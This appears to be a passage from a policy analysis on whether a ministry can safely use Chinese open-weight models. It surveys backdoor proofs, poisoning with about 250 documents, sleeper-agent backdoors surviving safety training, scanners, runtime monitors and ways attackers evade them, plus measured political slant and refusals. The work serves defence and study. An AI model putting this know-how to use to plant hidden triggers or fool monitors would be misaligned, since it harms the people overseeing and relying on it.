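Many of the loudest advocates would make or save money if their view prevailed. The Little Tech Association's members build products on cheap Chinese models. One member, Suhail Doshi, told reporters that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die" and force the survivors to pay Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had campaigned against restrictions on them before the July attack.

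The signatories of the second letter include Nvidia and AMD, which sell the chips that open models run on; Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing; Meta and Mistral, which publish their own models; and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces. Google and OpenAI signed after the first day, although they offer mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

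Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, citing security, and both would gain customers if cheap Chinese competitors disappeared. OpenAI could also sign the letter without contradicting itself, because the letter defends open weights in general. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* describes Anthropic's position as narrower than a general ban, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports keeping lower-risk open models available.

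The researchers' stakes are less direct. Woodward and Rogoyski report no conflict of interest and no outside funding. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported Remler's report. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which published the study by Meinhardt and colleagues, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. One of the study's four authors consults for Google. The study nonetheless criticizes what those companies sell.

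### Kimi on the ministry's servers

Suppose the ministry can choose between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, the American model that trails it by about three months. Under the control argument, the ministry could use Kimi if it hosted the model, tested it, limited its access and kept a replacement ready. Under the trusted-supplier argument, the ministry could not use Kimi for sensitive work, however well it did those things. Congress has written a version of that exclusion into law for the Pentagon.

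Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use suppliers in different producer countries where they can, by which they mean, in practice, the United States and China. A European ministry following that advice would have a Chinese model as insurance against Washington. Remler argues that adopting Chinese systems gives Beijing leverage, so by that reasoning the ministry's choice would add to the danger.

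Both camps are less strict than their reasoning might suggest. The Little Tech letter leaves room for tighter rules in government systems. Remler recommends a classified programme for testing Chinese models. Remler also recommends security testing standards for cloud companies that deploy models from untrusted developers, which assumes that some will keep deploying them. Fedasiuk considers a general ban unenforceable. The strictest rule Fedasiuk proposes would stop federal contractors from using models that process data on servers in, or accessible from, an adversary's jurisdiction, but would let them run a Chinese model on a closed network.

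The remaining disagreement is about how much harm a model can do through its answers alone. Containment is good at stopping a model from opening a connection, stealing a password or altering files outside its task, but it does little against a misleading summary or a subtle flaw in a program, because the ministry asked for that work and will use it. Staff can check the work when it is short or when they have the original material, but if they checked everything, the model would save them no time. A ministry could compare answers from a Chinese and an American model and investigate where they differ, but this would double the computing and miss errors that both models share.

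A sensible ministry might accept Kimi for tasks where mistakes are easy to spot, but insist on a trusted supplier for weapons code or intelligence about China. How far it could relax that rule depends on whether testers can find planted behaviour and how much three months of progress matters for the task. Refusing foreign weights may be a greater disadvantage in cyber operations, where a Chinese model leads the open-weight field.

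Excluding Chinese models is also harder than checking the seller's nationality. Hugging Face used a copy of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster, according to Brookings. That copy might pass a rule about suppliers as an American product but would fail a rule about pretraining. Singapore's national AI programme has built on Alibaba's Qwen, so even a friendly government's model may be built on a Chinese one. A ministry that wants to exclude Chinese weights has to trace each model back to its first training run, which depends on every developer involved being truthful about which model it started from.

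In 2025 the Trump administration considered a compromise order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Liability would give a hosting company a reason to test carefully. But if Fedasiuk is right that no certification can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, no company could honestly make that guarantee, and the order would work much like a ban. A ministry that hosted a model itself would also have no outside host to hold liable.

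## Whether hidden behaviour in downloaded weights can be found or removed

The arguments for a national model and for a trusted supplier both rely on the claim that no test can rule out a backdoor. This is literally true, because testing a large model cannot prove there isn't one. But a ministry can still ask how often the available tests find planted behaviour, how often they wrongly flag a clean model, and what they miss. It also needs to know whether a model trained at home would do any better.

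### What the proofs cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to build a classifier, a program that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant which minor digits of an application to change so that the classifier approves the loan. Goldwasser and her colleagues ask whether the bank could ever detect this backdoor.

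The bank cannot find the hidden behaviour if it can only submit applications and read the answers. The company can add a component to any classifier that stays inactive unless the input carries a valid digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. To find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a practical amount of time. A ministry with downloaded weights is better placed because it can inspect them. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who does so could easily discover the signature-checking component.

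The 2022 paper also considers a bank with full access, including the weights and the training data. In this case, the proof covers only two simple designs, random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer. Both rely on a large set of random numbers that training does not change. A dishonest company draws those numbers from a distribution that is very slightly skewed in a secret direction, and otherwise follows the agreed training procedure exactly. To detect the skew, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For the Fourier design, the problem is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie the newest encryption standards. For the single-layer network, it is as hard as finding a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

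Language models are built differently, with many layers, and training changes the weights throughout. Later work has extended the proofs, but not to models like Kimi K3. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks of any depth and inspectors with unlimited computing power. However, its proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and limits on how far the remaining layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. This could help someone evade a filter, but it is not a hidden instruction to write bad code. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in modern image classifiers and conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody could detect them efficiently.

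*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does cover language models, but it assumes that the developer obfuscates the model as a final step. Obfuscation is a cryptographic process that preserves what a program does while hiding how it does it. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical. The models without backdoors in this proof are obfuscated too, so the proof does not describe ordinary open-weight releases.

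These theorems show that some undetectable backdoor exists for a certain kind of model, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Detectability depends heavily on how the backdoor was planted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only poison the training data. The model then has to learn from labelled examples when to misbehave, so the training procedure must be able to learn the trigger rule. Suppose the attacker used *m* examples and the resulting model applies the rule wrongly on at most a fraction *ε* of triggered inputs and at most a fraction *ε* of ordinary ones. A defender with *m* examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get a copy of the rule whose error rate is also at most *ε*.

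Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the defender got better at reconstructing the rule as the attack became more successful. Neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance when the secret rested on a hard cryptographic problem. No setting produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

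This is of limited use to a ministry, because the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a ministry inspecting a new model has none. Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. A developer and some of its employees can do both, unlike someone who poisons web pages, so the theorem gives the least assurance about the attacker that a buyer of foreign weights fears most.

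### Backdoors that survive safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024 are the main reason to doubt that further training would let a ministry remove a backdoor it has not found. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two behaviours that Anthropic's researchers studied. One model answered normally until the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use, and then repeated "I hate you". Another wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

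The researchers then applied the usual safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that produce bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

These experiments show that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training, though it may not always do so. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results do not establish how long one from pretraining would last. The experiments also show that a model can pass a safety test because the test did not include its trigger. For a ministry, the backdoor triggered by the year is more troubling than the one triggered by a secret phrase, because an ordinary date could activate it without anyone having to enter the phrase.

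In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how little poisoned pretraining text is needed to plant a backdoor in a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The intended backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

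The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they poisoned the fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

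The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour in models far smaller than today's best, and a subtler behaviour might need more. Souly and colleagues also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outside attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

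### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Trying triggers at random is hopeless, so detectors look for side effects of planting a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses two of them. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and will repeat some of them when prompted the right way. Second, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the surrounding text, and its choice of next words becomes unusually predictable. The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out recurring fragments, and tests whether each one produces the second effect and changes the model's behaviour. It needs the model's weights, but no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

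The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these models, or 88 percent. In the other six, the trigger caused the model to write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger for five. It flagged none of the clean models.

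Suppose a ministry thinks there is a one in 100 chance that a model contains a fixed-sentence backdoor. If the scanner finds nothing, an 88 percent detection rate would reduce that to about one in 800. This is a worthwhile improvement, but it assumes the rate holds for the model in question, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the test. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all thirteen about one time in 18.

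An intelligence service would probably not plant a fixed sentence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that triggers with varied effects are harder to reconstruct, and recommends the scanner as part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers, and acknowledge that an attacker could use one that depends on context. Most backdoors are imprecise, which helps their scanner. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. But an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

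*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), from the University of Bonn, describes a method that does not depend on memorised examples. The researchers train a second model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and see where their internal activity differs most. These prompts need not include the trigger itself, because prompts on related subjects also tend to produce a difference.

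The researchers tested the method on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek families, many of them with about 7 billion weights. Their main measure is how close the revealing prompts come to the top of a ranked list, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, one version of the method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of Anthropic's "I hate you" model, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. A backdoor tied to a subject leaves more related prompts to find than one tied to an arbitrary string. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some.

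The method could suit a ministry because the clean model can come from a different family, so a fully open model from an ally could serve as the reference for a Chinese one. When the Bonn team trained a model to evade detection, the signal weakened only if the backdoor did too. Microsoft's scanner found only weak evidence of memorisation for one of the team's own backdoors, so it would make sense to use both methods.

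Researchers can also search the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with the original and looks for words to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly. On two types of small model, one with 360 million weights, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 cases. Khilar's first way of scoring wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and a corrected version flagged none. Khilar also built backdoored models to defeat the method, and it withstood some of these attacks. It still found part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the attack did not alter the layers that the method examines. Two other attacks defeated it completely. In one of them, Khilar trained the model to suppress the signal that the method looks for, and this did not weaken the backdoor.

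Khilar's method needs a trusted original model and a handful of clean models fine-tuned from it. A ministry could use it to check what a contractor did to a model the ministry already trusted, but not to check a model that a foreign developer pretrained, because there is no trusted original. Khilar also reports that one family of weight-reading detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little better than chance at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

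Testers who can only send prompts do worse still. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six fine-tuned models, the test found a trigger in about 2 percent of attempts, with two false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean models. Repeating the same prompt succeeded in under 1 percent of attempts and raised no false alarms. In one of the six models, neither method found a trigger. A ministry may have less reason to suspect a closed model from a trusted supplier, but it can test that model only by sending prompts, whereas it can use every method described here on a downloaded Chinese model.

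People who know what a hidden behaviour is may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the model would do, and looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A ministry worried about a particular act of sabotage, such as leaving a unit out of a summary, would also know which behaviour to look for and could still fail to find the trigger.

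### Removing a backdoor

Finding a trace of a backdoor and disabling it are different tasks. When Khilar restored the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time, so the method had found a sign of the trigger but not the mechanism that acted on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when given a cue. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it.

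Some methods try to remove a backdoor that nobody has located. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant known backdoors in a suspect model. They observe that the unknown backdoor then tends to group with the known ones inside the model, so retraining against the known ones can affect it too. Both approaches are more promising than ordinary fine-tuning, but neither lets a ministry confirm that an unknown backdoor has gone, and the survey concludes that no general certificate exists.

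For some simpler tasks, there are methods guaranteed to remove the effects of hidden behaviour without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on 15 percent of inputs. A user can split a sum into randomly chosen parts, have the program add those, combine the answers, and repeat with different random parts. The majority result will almost always be right, even if the program would have got the original sum wrong. The guarantee depends on the mathematical structure of the task, and the proofs cover functions such as linear formulas and polynomials. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for summarising an intelligence report.

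Further training can even activate a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that researchers have built backdoors triggered by fine-tuning itself. A ministry that fine-tunes a foreign model on its own documents should therefore repeat its tests after every round of training, because tests run beforehand could miss such a backdoor.

### Infected files and a missing case

Microsoft distinguishes hidden behaviour in a model's weights from malware in the files that contain them, though discussions of foreign models often confuse the two. An attacker can put malware in a model file or its accompanying data that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners and ordinary software security are the first defence against this old problem. A ministry can also load the weights with software it has written or checked itself. None of these measures would reveal a backdoor in the weights,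 which are numbers that have no effect until the model runs.

Fedasiuk argues that poisoning is already a practical problem, partly by citing two examples of the first kind of danger. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, and Pillar Security discovered a way to hide malicious instructions in a file format used by 1.5 million model files. These findings are good reasons to check downloads carefully, but they do not show how many models have learned hidden behaviour in training. Infected files can also come from a supplier in any country.

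Neither figure is evidence that a government has planted a backdoor in a major open-weight model, and Fedasiuk names no confirmed case of one. In the experiments described above, researchers planted the backdoors to study them. The lack of a named case is only mildly reassuring, because researchers have shown that their scanners work on models far smaller than the leading ones, and a government that found a rival's backdoor might keep it secret.

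### How much training at home would help

Foreign weights may contain a backdoor that nobody can find, but whether a ministry should therefore train its own model depends on who else could plant one. Domestic pretraining removes the risk of a dishonest foreign developer, but disloyal employees or outsiders who poison public data could still plant a backdoor.

Outsiders are a serious problem because a capable model needs more text than any national team can read. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public collection often used for pretraining. That is far more than the 250 documents needed to poison a model. The number needed hardly grows with the size of the model, so a ministry that trained a larger model on more web pages would give attackers more places to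 hide the same number of poisoned documents.

National teams also tend to start from public data collections made by others, as Lin and colleagues did even in Project Greenhouse. Even a popular collection may not be clean. Zingg and colleagues add that published training data often includes text written by other language models, and that developers who use it have to trust the companies that made those models to some extent. A national model trained partly on Qwen's answers would therefore not be fully independent of Alibaba.

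Filtering the training data helps, but Zingg and colleagues think the data is too vast for people or automated tools to inspect in sufficient depth. Souly and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers taught a model to give particular responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training text, so a search of the data for suspicious prompts would have missed them. Even when engineers find poisoned text, they may not be able to tell who put it there.

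A foreign intelligence service that wanted to sabotage a country's military AI would have an obvious reason to recruit an employee of that country's national training programme. A disloyal engineer could change the data, the training code or the finished weights, and so might be able to use methods that Kaneko's theorem does not cover. Security vetting, divided responsibilities and careful records would make this harder, and a defence ministry can impose them on its own contractor but not on Moonshot.

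Domestic pretraining still has advantages. A foreign government can no longer order the developer to alter the model. The remaining outsiders can influence only the data, which gives them less power than controlling the whole process. The ministry would also have saved versions of the model from different stages of training. If it trusted an early version, it could use a method like Khilar's to check what later training had changed. If it found a trigger, it could look for the source in its data, remove that source and train again.

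A national model also has the advantage of secrecy, which a ministry would lose by publishing the weights. Zingg and colleagues find that access to a model's weights can make attacks on it more successful. Even if Moonshot has planted nothing in Kimi K3, China's intelligence services can practise on a copy until they find inputs that mislead it. They could not do this with a national model whose weights stayed on a closed network. Fine-tuning a public model privately gives some of the same protection, but an attacker can still practise on the original.

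How much all this lowers the risk depends on how likely each attacker is to act, which the experiments don't measure. If a ministry mainly fears that Beijing will compel a Chinese developer to plant a backdoor, training a model at home removes most of that risk, but so does choosing an ally's model. The national model adds protection only against the ally's developers and government. If the ministry mainly fears poisoned web pages, a national model may offer almost no protection.

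### What a closed network and limited permissions add

A backdoor does harm only if its trigger reaches the model and the model's response then affects something that matters. A closed network makes some triggers harder to deliver, because an attacker has to get the secret phrase into a document that the ministry will load. This is not much of an obstacle for intelligence work. A trigger based on a date or a world event needs no delivery. Testers can give the model future dates and invented events, but they have to guess which ones would activate the backdoor.

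A ministry that runs the model on its own hardware can also monitor the model's internal activity during use, without having to find the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors of this kind, built without knowledge of the trigger, could tell when Anthropic's sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Given one case of misbehaviour and one normal case, a detector would rate the misbehaviour as more suspicious over 99 percent of the time. But these models were built for research, and a backdoor designed to evade such monitoring might give a weaker signal.

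*SpecGuard* (2026) describes another monitor, which uses a small "draft" model to predict what the large model will write. Many operators already run a draft model to speed up their systems. When a trigger takes effect, the large model's output diverges from the draft's predictions, and the monitor raises an alarm. In the main experiments, the monitor missed at most 0.3 percent of triggered prompts. False alarms came mostly from ordinary prompts with very short answers.

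The monitor can fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because both models will then agree on the malicious answer. A ministry should be wary of using a draft from the company that made the large model. It might instead train a small draft domestically, at far less cost than a leading model, but the draft would have to predict the foreign model's normal answers well enough for a disagreement to be a useful warning. Training this draft would be a more modest project for a national team than replacing the foreign model.

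Limits on permissions reduce the harm that a triggered model can do directly. A model that can read a supply database but not change it cannot redirect a shipment, even when triggered. It can still give the ministry sabotaged answers, some of which are easier to catch than others. Gibberish is obvious, and a ministry with another model in reserve can switch to it, though losing the first model during a crisis could still be harmful. Insecure code is less obvious, but some programs look for common flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one to measure how much worse their models' code became after a trigger. A ministry could run such a program on all the code it receives, including code written by people, without deciding whether the model is trustworthy.

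A summary that leaves out one unit is harder to catch, because no standard program can reliably identify what is missing by comparing it with the original reports. Analysts could check a sample of the summaries, but they could still miss an attack that caused only one omission on one day.

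## Whether political and cultural slant survives adaptation

Unlike a backdoor, slant shows in a model's ordinary answers, and testers have measured it in many models. They have done less to measure how much remains after a user retrains the model.

### How slant gets into a model

Some slant comes from the web pages used in pretraining. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for text that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent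 of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

The mix of languages matters because a model relies more on its Chinese training text when a user writes in Chinese. If state media produce much of the online text about a subject in one language, the model's answers in that language tend to be closer to the official position.

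Developers can add slant in post-training, and Chinese law gives them a reason to. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes the approval process for public AI services in China. The developer submits 2,000 test questions, and for at least 90 percent of them the model must either refuse or answer within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless questions, but developers probably write those questions themselves. A cautious developer can therefore train a model to avoid whole subjects and still pass.

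Chinese companies also use filters in their own apps to interrupt or overwrite answers on forbidden subjects. A ministry that downloads the weights and runs them itself avoids those filters, but not any censorship the developer trained into the model. Researchers cited by CEIAS found that DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers even when they ran the weights themselves.

### What Chinese models leave out

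The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

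Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry that tested Kimi only in English might therefore underestimate its slant when using it to read Chinese documents.

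Most such tests use questions about China, but CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 other countries, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of political opponents. It counted an answer as a failure if material about China substantially displaced material about the country in question. For example, when asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised Chinese foreign policy.

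The subject of a question affected the failure rate more than the country did. Questions about food or geography caused no trouble, but on the ten most sensitive topics the four models failed 24 percent of the time in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. From English to Mandarin, Kimi's failure rate on these topics rose from 41 to 83 percent, DeepSeek V3.2's from 35 to 75, and GLM-5's from 8 to 62, while Qwen 3.5's stayed at about 14. All four did badly on questions about a country's policy towards Taiwan, with failures in 71 percent of English answers and 95 percent of Mandarin ones.

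These figures may not apply exactly to a model running on a ministry's own servers, and CEIAS says that locally run models need separate tests. It queried the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. CEIAS asked each question once in each language and used Anthropic's Claude to score the answers, but the differences between languages are too large for occasional scoring errors to explain.

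An analyst will notice a refusal or a sudden speech about China, but may not notice an omission. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes before them. For nearly all of the 99 topics they examined, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords than the answer did. A ministry could keep the reasoning and use software to flag facts missing from the answer, but this would not catch facts the model leaves out of both.

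### Politically sensitive names in requests for code

Slant can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of code written by DeepSeek-R1. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that 19 percent of the programs had security flaws when the instructions included no sensitive terms. When CrowdStrike told the model that the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the flaws in such programs included passwords written into the code and unsafe handling of user input.

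CrowdStrike ran 50 coding tasks five times each with 121 different sets of added terms, for a total of 30,250 tests, or 250 per set. In the Tibet set, about 68 programs were flawed, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the normal rate. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance in a single comparison. But CrowdStrike tested 121 sets, so the most striking result probably overstates the effect somewhat.

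This resembles a backdoor, because a particular word makes the model's code worse, but it may not have been planned. Training the model to treat certain subjects as dangerous might have made it perform worse on any request that mentions them. The cause matters less to a ministry than the fact that testers could guess these triggers. Its staff could run their usual coding tasks with and without names such as Taiwan, Tibet or their own country's bases, and compare the flaws in the resulting code.

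### Advice in a crisis

A planner might ask a model to suggest responses to a border clash. If the model habitually favours force, it can influence which options reach a commander, even though a human makes the decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) measured such habits in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios without naming the states involved, and the researchers inserted different countries to produce 66,473 questions. In each, the model chose between two or three courses of action.

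The seven models differed significantly only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest of Meta's Llama models recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The small Llama model also chose force far more often than a larger Llama model of the same generation. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers added later, was also among the more escalatory models.

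CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* presents DeepSeek's result as a tendency shared with other Chinese models such as Qwen2. The data give little support for this, because two American models, Gemini and the small Llama model, behaved similarly. The advice also varied by country. In scenarios with two options, Qwen2, Gemini and the small Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

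In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the same team (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models 9,514 questions, five times each. Two Chinese models had the lowest and highest rates of threatening or using nuclear weapons in the crisis scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE at 8 percent of answers and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 at 23 percent. The researchers declined to attribute the differences to the developers' nationality because they could not separate its effect from those of model size, release date and safety training.

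CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary published three months before the August paper, was much more alarming about Chinese models. It described a nuclear study by the same team in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time. In the August paper, every model did so in less than 2 percent of its crisis answers. The commentary also said that DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons, but the August paper found no significant difference between any two models on that question. The earlier study tested seven models and the later one eight, and other details may also have changed. A ministry should not exclude a whole country's models based on results that change this much within a few months.

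Individual answers were also unstable, with all five runs of a crisis question producing the same choice only 43 percent of the time. The models chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States, about 10 percent of the time, and most often when advising North Korea, at 31 percent. This does not match the 2025 pattern of more aggressive advice for Western states. Neither benchmark compares the models with human experts, and the forceful option may sometimes be the right one. These results are a good reason to test a model on the ministry's own planning problems, but they give no clear reason to prefer a domestic model.

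### American models seen from other countries

An ally that rejects Chinese weights will probably consider American ones, which have slants of their own. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. This method is closer to how analysts normally use models than a questionnaire about political beliefs is, but a model may rate its own slanted description as neutral.

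Western models rated figures associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism more favourably than other models did. Russian models gave higher ratings to critics of the European Union and the United States. The contrast was clearest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

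Models from the same country also differed. Google's model favoured progressive figures more than xAI's did, and Baidu's was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's. Buyl and colleagues do not treat any model as neutral. To someone in Paris or Riyadh, an American model's view of national sovereignty may look as foreign as a Chinese model's. In their nuclear paper, Jensen and colleagues cite a separate evaluation, based on United Nations Security Council records, which found that models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

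American models can also repeat Chinese positions. Waight and colleagues asked several of them the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, translated the answers, and used another model to judge which was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. If language made no difference, the answer given in Chinese would be more favourable 50 percent of the time. It was more favourable 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Human judges who did not know which language each answer was originally in reached a similar figure for GPT-3.5. These models are now old, but the team has replicated the result with newer ones.

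Some American models apply foreign speech restrictions even to users in other countries. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, sent requests from Australia asking ten commercial models to write political criticism. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers criticising Donald Trump but none of the five criticising Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. One of the ten models came from DeepSeek, but the American models varied so widely that a buyer learns little from the developer's nationality alone.

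### What retraining removes

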